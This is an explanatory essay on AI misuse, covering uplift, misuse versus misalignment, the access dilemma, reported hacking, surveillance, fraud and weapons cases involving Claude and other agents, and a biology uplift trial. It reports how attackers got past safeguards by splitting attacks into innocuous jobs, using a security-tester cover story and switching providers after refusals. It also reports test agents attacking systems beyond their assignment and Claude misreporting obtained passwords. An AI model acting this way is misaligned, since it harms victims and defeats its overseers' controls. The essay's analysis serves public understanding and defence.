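# Powerful AI in the hands of careless or malicious people

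## The concern and the terms it uses

AI misuse is harm done with an artificial intelligence system that is doing what the person directing it wants. That person may be a malicious actor, such as a fraudster, spy or would-be poisoner, who intends harm or an illegitimate gain of power. Misuse can also come from a careless actor, a person or organisation that intends no harm but causes or permits it by neglecting foreseeable risks.

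The concern has grown with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One such model can write software, summarise scientific papers and imitate a colleague's prose, all of which are useful to people with bad intentions. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that grew out of a 2023 intergovernmental summit.

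### The argument in steps

1. AI raises what one person can do.
2. Some of the people who gain access to AI, or control over it, will be malicious or careless.
3. People built the existing checks on such behaviour for weaker tools, or relied on the fact that a large harmful project needs many hands, some of which will refuse, leak or bungle.
4. So serious harm can follow even if the AI obeys perfectly.

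The second step is hard to dispute with a user base of that size. The other two premises carry the weight.

The first depends on uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available to them. A chatbot that recites a library book gives very little uplift. Bengio and colleagues have more evidence to draw on in computer security than in biology. They cite a competition in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with limited human oversight) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In biology, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons, but this does not demonstrate uplift. It is also hard to assess how much the need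 for materials still holds novices back. The review covers only evidence published before December 2025, and even in computer security it leaves open whether attackers or defenders gain more.

The third step is easiest to see in surveillance. Tracking one citizen's calls and movements across a city used to take a roomful of staff. The explainer *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, on the forum LessWrong, relays the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that AI can search all the phone calls and camera footage quickly and cheaply, and can look back at what a person did before anyone suspected them. A government that can do this without the staff no longer needs their consent. This step is plausible but largely unmeasured. AI may replace the staff, but someone still has to make the arrest, and the checks that courts and newspapers provide never depended on the staff.

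One objection is that all this is true of every powerful technology. Fire, for example, can be used to cook food or to burn down a village. The objection is correct as far as it goes, and the dispute is then about degree: how large the uplift is, how many people get it, and whether existing checks can keep up.

Experts who have estimated the danger do not consider it remote. Rai (2026), in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, describes a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland that asked 272 AI experts to assess 24 risks. AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks were among the five risks with the highest expected severity up to 2030, as was concentration of power. The study put the probability of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks within five years at 12%, even with practical countermeasures. This figure is a judgement, not a frequency, and "catastrophe" included financial losses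 above $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths, so 12% is not the probability of mass death alone.

### Misuse and misalignment

Misalignment is a different problem: an AI system pursuing something that neither its developer nor its user intended. An email assistant can illustrate both.

An example of misuse is a fraudster getting the assistant to write a convincing message, in the voice of a company's director, that tells the accounts department to transfer money before the end of the day.

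*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of risks from AI on the scale of whole societies, describes a hypothetical email helper that suggests replies and explains them to the user in private. Its makers train it on positive feedback, which it gets whenever a user sends the suggested text. Users turn out to send more of the suggestions when the helper makes them nervous, for example by pointing out that a friend might be jealous or offended. Over years, the advice drifts towards secrecy and fear of giving offence, until many people have become excessively distrustful of one another. This is a case of misalignment because nobody at the company wanted this result and no user asked for it.

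The remedies differ too. In the story, the makers wish they had asked users how they felt about their email. That better measure of success might well have fixed the helper, but it would not have stopped the fraudster, who would also have had a better assistant to use.

Yeni Şafak's *Tech chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, warned the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 about bioterrorists who use AI to create weapons and, separately, about models whose capabilities grow faster than their developers' ability to control them. He asked for common testing standards that cover both dangers.

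The word "aligned" can be ambiguous because it doesn't specify whose intentions the model should follow. A model that refuses to help a fraudster is following its developer's wishes over its user's. This protects people well if the developer's intentions are good, but it doesn't protect them from the developer.

Real cases often mix the two. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. By Rai's account, the agents exploited weaknesses in the test environment, and Amodei described them as attacking targets unrelated to their assignment. No one told them to, so the attack itself counts as misalignment. But people designed the test, decided what the agents could reach and judged the arrangement safe enough, and whether they neglected a foreseeable risk is a question about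 human conduct. A case can also begin with misuse, as when a criminal sets an agent to work and it goes further than the criminal meant.

The distinction is still useful. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that misuse, misalignment and organisational failure interact, but they treat them separately because their causes and suitable safeguards may differ. They also note that misuse can do severe harm through systems with little autonomy, so limits on what AI may do unsupervised will not prevent all misuse.

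### Four positions from which people direct AI

Who is giving the instructions matters as much as what the instructions are.

An outside user gets the product as the developer released it, with any refusals and monitoring included. Most public discussion of misuse is about these users. Each has limited reach, but there are very many of them, and the developer knows almost nothing about most of them.

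An employee of an AI developer may be able to access a version of the model without safeguards, the model's files, or the training process that determines how it behaves. The checks on this access are ordinary for a workplace that handles dangerous goods, such as access controls, logs, and required approval by a second person.

Leaders of AI companies do not need to get around the safeguards, because they decide what those safeguards are. They also choose what to train, when to release it, who gets access and what the model will refuse. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, was referring to this position when he told the Human Rights Council that "a handful of men has almost unlimited power over AI", as quoted in Gizmodo's *UN Human Rights Chief Says a 'Handful of Men'*. "Almost unlimited" overstates their power, since they answer to investors, courts and regulators, but none of those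 checks are part of the technology itself.

People can be careless at this level without seeming malicious. Critch and Russell tell a story about a firm, X-corp, whose automated testing system learns to win users by causing problems among them that only X-corp's tools solve. Some employees complain, but the firm keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. One of them gets an outside non-profit to audit the firm, but the system is too opaque to analyse, no rule requires it to be transparent, and the auditors find no fault.

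Governments hold the most awkward position. They buy AI, can build it, and can put legal pressure on the companies that make it, yet everyone also expects them to restrain the other three. Critch and Russell suggest that safeguards that stop criminals might also stop a state without a strong AI laboratory. They offer much less for dealing with more capable states. Engineers can refuse to design autonomous weapons, and researchers can work on AI that helps rivals negotiate, though they call the second idea a long shot.

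### Where the idea comes from

The modern literature starts with a paper about attackers, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). The paper argued that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and so more common, make new kinds of attack possible, and make the typical attack better targeted and harder to trace. It divided the dangers into threats to digital, physical and political security, and the political threats already included states that use AI to watch and manipulate their own citizens.

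A year later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the problem to technology in general in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one day somebody may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His best-known example is a counterfactual world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would do it, whatever everyone else wanted. Bostrom concluded that a world with such a technology could become stable only through much stronger preventive policing and global governance. This conclusion is troubling because the policing would need surveillance on a scale that itself invites abuse.

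Critch and Russell came at the matter from accountability. Their classification asks whose actions led to a risk, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. Six types come out:

- harm for which no single party is responsible, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms together wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes
- effects bigger than the makers expected
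- effects worse than the makers expected
- wilful indifference, where the makers do not care about the moral consequences
- weaponisation by criminals
- weaponisation by states

Sorting this way shows whose behaviour has to change. It also covers negligent companies as well as terrorists, which a list of attacks cannot do.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* returns to a narrower category, malicious use, which Bengio and colleagues list alongside malfunctions and systemic risks as one of three kinds of risk from general-purpose AI. Malicious use covers four things: criminal activity with AI-generated content (scams, blackmail, intimate images made without consent), influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Concentration of power has no risk chapter of its own. The scheme covers outside users and hostile states well, but it is less suited to a company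 leader or a government that uses AI to escape the control of others.

Concentration of power here means control over decisive capabilities passing to so few people that others can no longer check them. The concern has moved up the diplomatic agenda. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, according to the United Nations record, a speaker listed it beside loss of human control and malicious use. On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Council that AI could "concentrate power in too few hands", as quoted in Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026). Rai counts this as one of the two major risks in Altman's speech, along with loss of human control. Altman runs one of the companies he was warning about, so he has a stake in the issue, but his statement shows that the worry has spread well beyond the industry's critics. He wanted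 governments to make the most important decisions. The day before Altman spoke, President Trump had told the UN that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, as ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports.

### Safeguards, and where the model runs

A technical safeguard is a protection built into a model or the system that serves it. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and check who their customers are. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Bengio and colleagues note that users can still sometimes get harmful answers through simple methods, such as rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps, which is why developers combine several safeguards.

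An institutional safeguard works through people and rules, such as laws, courts, company boards, audits, contracts, and liability for damage. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated their plans for managing the risks of more capable models. These plans are weak institutional safeguards, since most such commitments remain voluntary. Institutional and technical safeguards depend on each other. X-corp's auditors failed partly because no law required a system they could read, and partly because nobody had the technical means to read the one in use.

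How well a technical safeguard works depends on whose computer the model runs on. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can log and filter what people do and cut off their access. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that make up the model) and then run or alter it on their own machine.

Critch and Russell give the example of researchers who build a tool that describes photographs and don't want strangers to use it to track individuals. The researchers add a filter that blocks any picture containing a person before it reaches the tool. If the tool runs on their own server, users can't bypass the filter. If they release the whole program, a hacker can remove the filter and run the tool without it. Cryptographers have methods that might prevent this by scrambling a program so that it still works but nobody can separate its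 parts. Critch and Russell judged in 2023 that these methods were too inefficient to be practical.

Open-weight models have safeguards that are easier to remove, they run without monitoring, and their makers cannot recall them. They also bring large benefits to research and business, particularly for people with little money, as Bengio and colleagues stress. Hosting a model protects the public only as far as the host wants it to. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?* observes that in early 2024 a few Western companies controlled access to the most advanced models and had reason to turn away authoritarian projects because they feared a public backlash. That fear is a real incentive but not a very reliable one.

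### The access dilemma

Giving many people access to powerful AI means more bad actors can use it, but restricting access gives power to the few who still have it. Those few may also be bad actors, or may become careless once nobody can contradict them.

The case for wide access is partly about defence. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the world needs open-source AI to defend itself. His company had just been attacked, and Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that it relied on a Chinese model during the attack because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Safeguards meant to stop attackers had therefore hindered the victim. This is one incident, described by a man whose business is distributing open models, but it is plausible because a request to analyse malicious code looks much the same whoever sends it.

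The other part of the case is political. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said that concentrating all AI power in one company or country, even in the name of safety, would be "disastrously bad", as Metro Vaartha's *I share concerns about concentrated AI power* reports. He wanted to put the tools in people's hands and accept the downsides. OpenAI also makes its money by providing these tools. Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he went further at the UN, warning that anyone who claims to be the only trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else".

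Bostrom's home-made bomb illustrates the argument against openness. If a capability is dangerous enough, the benefits of openness don't justify the deaths that even a few malicious users could cause. A common compromise is restricted release, in which a developer gives a model, or its most dangerous functions, only to vetted users. This keeps the capability from most attackers and gives it to at least some defenders. But the company that owns the model chooses those users unless the law requires otherwise.

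## Hackers who used commercial AI agents

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that ran largely through Claude, its family of AI models, and cut off the accounts behind it. The company described the operation that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number.

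The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software. They built a program around it that split each attack into small technical jobs, handed the jobs to several copies of Claude and collected the results. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences, which is a common line of work.

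A person chose each target. Claude then mapped the target's computers, looked for weaknesses, prepared an attack and stopped for approval. People decided whether to go ahead with the break-in, whether to use stolen passwords to get further into the network, and which data to take. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the human operator for 5 to 20 minutes.

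Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. This estimate measures effort, so humans could still have made most of the decisions that a spy agency cares about. Choosing a target, for example, may take only a minute, but it determines whose data is stolen.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

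The cover story worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, investigators traced the operation, banned accounts as they found them, and alerted the authorities and the affected organisations.

Outsiders have had trouble checking this account. AI CERTs, a training company, reports that some researchers urged caution because there was little independent validation. Their caution was reasonable, since Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other companies could have looked for in their own records. It did publish such traces for many of the cases it disclosed in 2026.

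The other doubt is about how new the campaign was. The security company CrowdStrike accepted in *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* that the pace was new but called the techniques and tools "surprisingly conventional". Anthropic agrees that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers already use. So the campaign is evidence that AI gave a capable group more speed and scale. Anthropic also concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially attack on this scale, but a campaign by a well-resourced professional team cannot show that.

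### Less skilled attackers

CrowdStrike found better evidence about novices in four campaigns it documented from May to August 2026, in which AI agents chose and carried out actions. According to the Belarusian technology site kv.by, all four attackers used Claude Code and got past the safeguards of commercial models.

- A Spanish- and English-speaking attacker targeted at least 15 health organisations in Argentina. One agent picked the next step from a prepared plan and a second carried it out. The attacker stole login details, and medical records from at least one victim.
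- An attacker who probably spoke Chinese reached Claude through a Chinese intermediary service and attacked government bodies in two countries, as well as companies in Brazil and the United States.
- An attacker in Indonesia with limited technical training broke into several Indonesian government domains and some private companies.
- A Russian-speaking group stole data on corporate clients from an American supplier of customer-management software. A single command started a seven-stage process in which Claude Code had wide freedom to choose its methods.

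In the first case, Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026) reports break-ins at all 15 Argentine organisations, while kv.by describes the organisations as targets.

The Indonesian attacker's case is the most relevant to uplift. The attacker had only basic security knowledge and gave Claude Code 819 "skills" (reusable sets of instructions), mostly from public collections. The attacker occasionally had to prompt the model manually to keep it trying. The agent seems to have given this person new abilities, even though every technique was already available to others. The size of the gain is uncertain, because unskilled people were using ready-made tools to break into badly protected websites long before AI agents existed, and the accounts do not describe how well these sites were protected. CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that agents are turning basic intrusion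 into a commodity.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, has a stronger example. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations, partly through a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress that Claude helped to exploit. The activist then used tens of millions of stolen records to build a search engine where anyone could look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. Anthropic judges that campaigns of this size would have needed several skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic doesn't establish what this activist could have done without AI, but writing the exploit, running the break-ins and building the search engine is a lot of work for one person.

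### Skilled attackers, faster

Most of the other hacking cases involve people who were already skilled. A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to the known group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe. Its agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to detect a tool, because the attackers had to make another. Anthropic thinks that capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", repair their tools faster than defenders can respond.

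A Chinese-speaking group in Changsha included two undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. The group set up agents to search around the clock for unknown flaws in network and security products, and one search turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. New flaws give attackers more than a faster way to carry out old attacks, because nobody has a fix ready. But the group used the usual method of taking software apart, guessing where it might fail and testing the guess, and AI mainly allowed them to repeat it far more often.

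AI agents mostly helped criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, work faster. One of them broke into a software supplier and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another intrusion, a single stolen developer credential led to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

Anthropic writes that none of these operations depended on an entirely novel technique. It also writes that the more autonomous operations were not always the more severe ones. In several of the most serious break-ins, a human directed every step.

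By October 2026, a Chinese-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The group used ARTEX, an agent system built in China for security testing, mostly with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Adam Meyers, a senior CrowdStrike executive, said hackers at a keyboard typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while the rate with ARTEX could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

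CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 of the targets were compromised, though it had only moderate confidence in some of those cases. In its published analysis, it confirmed further activity inside the network at nine targets. The group also benefited from ordinary carelessness. In an attack on a Greek government body, Help Net Security reports, the human operator gave the agent a file from 2022 containing security keys that the victim had probably never changed. The agent used them to read mailboxes.

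AI also seems to have helped CyberCartel, a criminal group active since at least 2012, mainly by increasing the scale of its attacks. The Geek, a Russian technology site, reports that the group used AI agents to automate attacks on more than 400 Latin American organisations, including banks and mobile payment apps, and stole passwords and customer data with little human involvement. The findings come from the security firm Straiker and reached The Geek through two other outlets. It is unclear from the figure of 400 how many of the organisations attacked lost anything.

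### Spying, propaganda, fraud and weapons software

Hacking is only one of seven areas in Anthropic's September report. In several of the others, AI mainly replaced staff.

In Mali, a single consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform for all three national mobile operators, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The platform can produce a dossier on any phone number. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes these dossiers. Anthropic also found that an intelligence unit for religious affairs in China had shrunk from many teams of analysts to one office that produced thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Both cases support the argument that AI can remove the need for many people to cooperate, though Anthropic saw only the users' activity on its service.

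Another Chinese operator, who knew no Arabic, spent several days trying to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters. Claude wrote the messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in. A human interpreter could also have given the operator this new ability, but would have known about the operation.

AI helped propagandists publish more, but it didn't bring them much of an audience. Anthropic describes nine influence operations. One of them, which it traced to a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible response. The operations reached the widest real audience where state media distributed their material, for instance through a radio station in the Central African Republic.

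The main fraud case was a network of more than 20 dating apps, run by a Chinese studio that advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 people talked to more than 4,700 invented personas. The studio also paid workers, about one for every three AI profiles, to handle video calls and reassure suspicious users. Romance fraud used to need people to type the messages, but Claude sent about 2.36 million of them in those two weeks.

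Anthropic also disrupted six operations related to conventional weapons, four of which involved designing weapons or their software. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to develop guidance for rockets and missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Freelancers in Russia designed software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. A Chinese military researcher built software that ranked which enemy air defences to suppress first, and changed its standard scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

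These people already had the hardware and much of the expertise. Claude gave them programming labour, which may be what a small weapons programme lacks. However, Anthropic found no evidence that the Yemeni group had deployed a working weapon.

### What a provider can see

The provider of a hosted model can see the preparations for a crime. A social network usually notices a propaganda campaign once the posts are circulating, but Anthropic could read the plans, target lists and staff instructions while the operators were still drafting them. Users were often open about what they were doing. The Iranian propagandists hid their location with foreign phone numbers but then named their institutions in conversation. A user in Bangladesh who mass-produced invented news wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

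Anthropic can see only what happens on its own service. It had to rely on public sources and other companies to learn what happened to propaganda after it left Claude, and it could not tell whether some of the material ever reached its intended audience. Monitoring also doesn't always find a case without outside help. Anthropic learned of the Central African operation through a tip from investigators who track the Wagner mercenary group, and of one in Kenya through a tip from OpenAI.

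Attacks are much harder to detect when hackers split the work between AI providers. When one model refused a request, CyberCartel switched to another, moving between Claude, Grok (from Elon Musk's company xAI) and an agent from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A refusal may therefore stop one request but also prevent the provider from seeing the rest of the attack.

A series of thefts from South Korean financial firms in autumn 2026 shows how little of an attack one AI company might see. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that the suspected attacker ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek and used two other companies' models for further sessions. The attacker asked Claude, among other things, to help find Telegram groups where stolen Korean data might sell. That request looks suspicious but reveals very little about the break-ins. The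 dating-app studio also split its work among several companies' models, using Claude for conversation, a second company's model to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third for profile pictures.

Researchers at the security company Acronis found one operator who had connected more than 10 AI models to hacking tools and directed them through messaging apps. The operator's activity touched emergency services in Taiwan and universities in Thailand, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*.

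Companies can understand more of an operation if they share what they find. Anthropic passed details of the dating network to the other AI developers involved. Straiker reported its findings on CyberCartel to Anthropic and SpaceX, the company behind Grok, but had not managed to reach Moonshot.

Intermediaries also make it harder to identify users, since a provider may see only the reseller's account or, if someone has stolen an access key, an innocent customer's account. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and Moonshot of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude in order to train on the answers. If so, engineers who thought they were using DeepSeek to build a police case-management system in China were actually using Claude, and Anthropic could see their requests. The allegation rests on Anthropic's own investigation, and DeepSeek and Moonshot are its competitors.

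### What account bans achieve

Anthropic's standard response is to ban the accounts, train its detection systems on what it learned and warn others. This can end an operation that depends on Claude daily, such as a chatbot that talks to thousands of people. It does much less against finished products. The Malian platform runs on the intelligence service's own computers with a local model, so the ban stopped further engineering help but not the surveillance. The group in Yemen had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

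People also come back after being banned. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 accounts. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of copying Claude's abilities, and when it banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts. Bans raise a determined organisation's expenses and may delay it, but they do little to deter it.

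### A biased sample

Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable and novel, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse." It also found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which it attributes partly to stronger safeguards. But nobody outside the company can tell how much hacking was prevented and how much Anthropic failed to detect.

Published cases leave out attackers who were never detected, and those attackers are probably more careful. CrowdStrike could study the four summer campaigns because the attackers had left their files in publicly accessible folders, and the South Korean case was discovered in a similar way. Published cases may therefore make AI-assisted attackers seem clumsier and less numerous than they are.

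The companies also have a commercial interest in these cases. A dramatic case makes a developer's model look powerful and the developer look vigilant, and CrowdStrike sells protection against the attacks it describes. Their findings are still worth considering. Anthropic published embarrassing details, including a case in which Claude refused a Chinese security user and then, after further prompting, produced guidance that named 10 private citizens for police "control". But the companies' interests are a reason to be careful with claims about uplift, since none of these investigators could compare an attack with the same attack carried out without AI.

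A larger set of cases comes from Anthropic, which examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, the most common use. The data cover only accounts that Anthropic caught.

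SiliconANGLE reports that CrowdStrike's yearly count of all intrusions, with or without AI, rose by only about 4%, compared with 27% a year earlier, even though the new count includes automated attacks that earlier ones left out. CrowdStrike attributes this to attackers putting their time into fewer, more complex campaigns. AI had not produced a surge in the total by then, but that may have changed in the autumn. The Vanguard USA reports that CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, before the month was over.

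## Whether AI helps novices make biological weapons

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin, a chemical weapon, on the Tokyo subway. They killed 13 people but had hoped to kill far more. The cult had plenty of money, its own laboratories and some followers with science degrees, but too little practical skill to make its weapons work well. It also spent years trying to make biological weapons, and those attempts caused no known deaths.

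*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) breaks the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three parts: how often people try, how often they succeed and how severe the result is. Aum was willing to try repeatedly but rarely succeeded. If AI could have supplied the skill it lacked, the danger would have grown even if nobody else had wanted such a weapon. The quantity to measure is therefore uplift. A model that beats virologists in a written exam provides uplift only if it helps a would-be attacker do better in the laboratory than they would with a search engine.

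### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real equipment. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) Earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic, were very small or short.

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. In the summer of 2025, they each worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial measured what they could teach regardless of what they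 would normally refuse.

There were five tasks, which together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence:

- measuring very small volumes of liquid
- keeping human cells alive
- assembling pieces of DNA
- producing a harmless virus
- measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA

Staff told the participants what to achieve but not how. They had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

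Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of the three middle tasks as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is almost no evidence about whether AI helps.

Some of the smaller results suggested a benefit from AI. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The gap in success rates just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

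Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI reducing the success rate or more than doubling it. They estimated a probability of about 85% that AI helped at least somewhat.

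These results make a very large effect unlikely, at least for ordinary novices using mid-2025 models. If AI had made novices five or ten times as likely to succeed at each task, the difference would have been visible in the results. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the three core tasks, so they overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them.

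The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it, and if AI had tripled them, about a 75% chance. The trial also measured how the average participant did, but making a weapon takes only one unusually able and persistent person, and the 77 volunteers may not have included anyone like that.

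The models did well on biology tests but helped novices little, partly because they made mistakes that novices could not spot. They gave usable instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, which an expert might have noticed. Participants who used AI more did no better at the cell task. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for work that people learn by watching someone do it.

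The trial was easier than making a weapon because someone else had bought the materials and set up the laboratory, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into a single project. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and get more practice with AI than the four hours of training that participants received. Newer models may also make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Only a similar trial with the models of 2026 could show how much has changed.

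### What Anthropic says about its newer models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. CB-1 is more relevant to novices, who might try to copy known weapons. CB-2 is mainly about people who already have skills and resources, because inventing a new weapon requires research.

Anthropic says tests clearly showed that two of its 2025 models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Their safeguards were therefore mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. The company says it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models, and it released Claude Fable 5 with filters that block a much wider range of biological questions. Like the safeguards that several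 developers added in 2025, these filters are a precaution and do not show that AI makes people more able to build biological weapons.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes the models' abilities and risks, goes further. It says that without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Both statements can be true, because a model could save a capable team a great deal of work without helping it invent a new weapon. But whether significant help crosses the threshold is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic is judging a model it sells.

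This doesn't contradict the trial, because Hong and colleagues studied beginners with older models, while Anthropic's warning is about a newer model and groups with resources. Such groups can employ people who recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and know how to carry out the advice, so AI could plausibly help them more than it helped the students in the trial.

### Scientists who used Claude for risky research

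In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described five biological cases, all involving working scientists. The company does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

The case with the clearest warning signs began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's developer had arranged for another company's model to answer questions that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The research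 went ahead, and Claude later helped edit some of the results.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters limited this work to two of Anthropic's weakest models. The company thinks the models' help was mostly clerical, but also that the research group probably had samples of the virus.

In a third case, someone used a much stronger model, Opus 5, to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was on relatives of the smallpox virus and included the central hypothesis and the experimental plan. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

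The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher used Claude to catalogue animal venoms and design new molecules based on them, with the stated goal of finding painkillers and other medicines. Someone could have used the same catalogue to design molecules that paralyse. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. The filters let most of this work through because Anthropic had built them to keep known weapons from novices, and these users were experts working on new compounds.

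These cases are weak evidence about novices, because the scientists already had training and, in several cases, funding and laboratories. Claude saved them time, which is a kind of uplift, but Anthropic doesn't show that they couldn't have done the work without it. The company says the cases are not evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. It looked at 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

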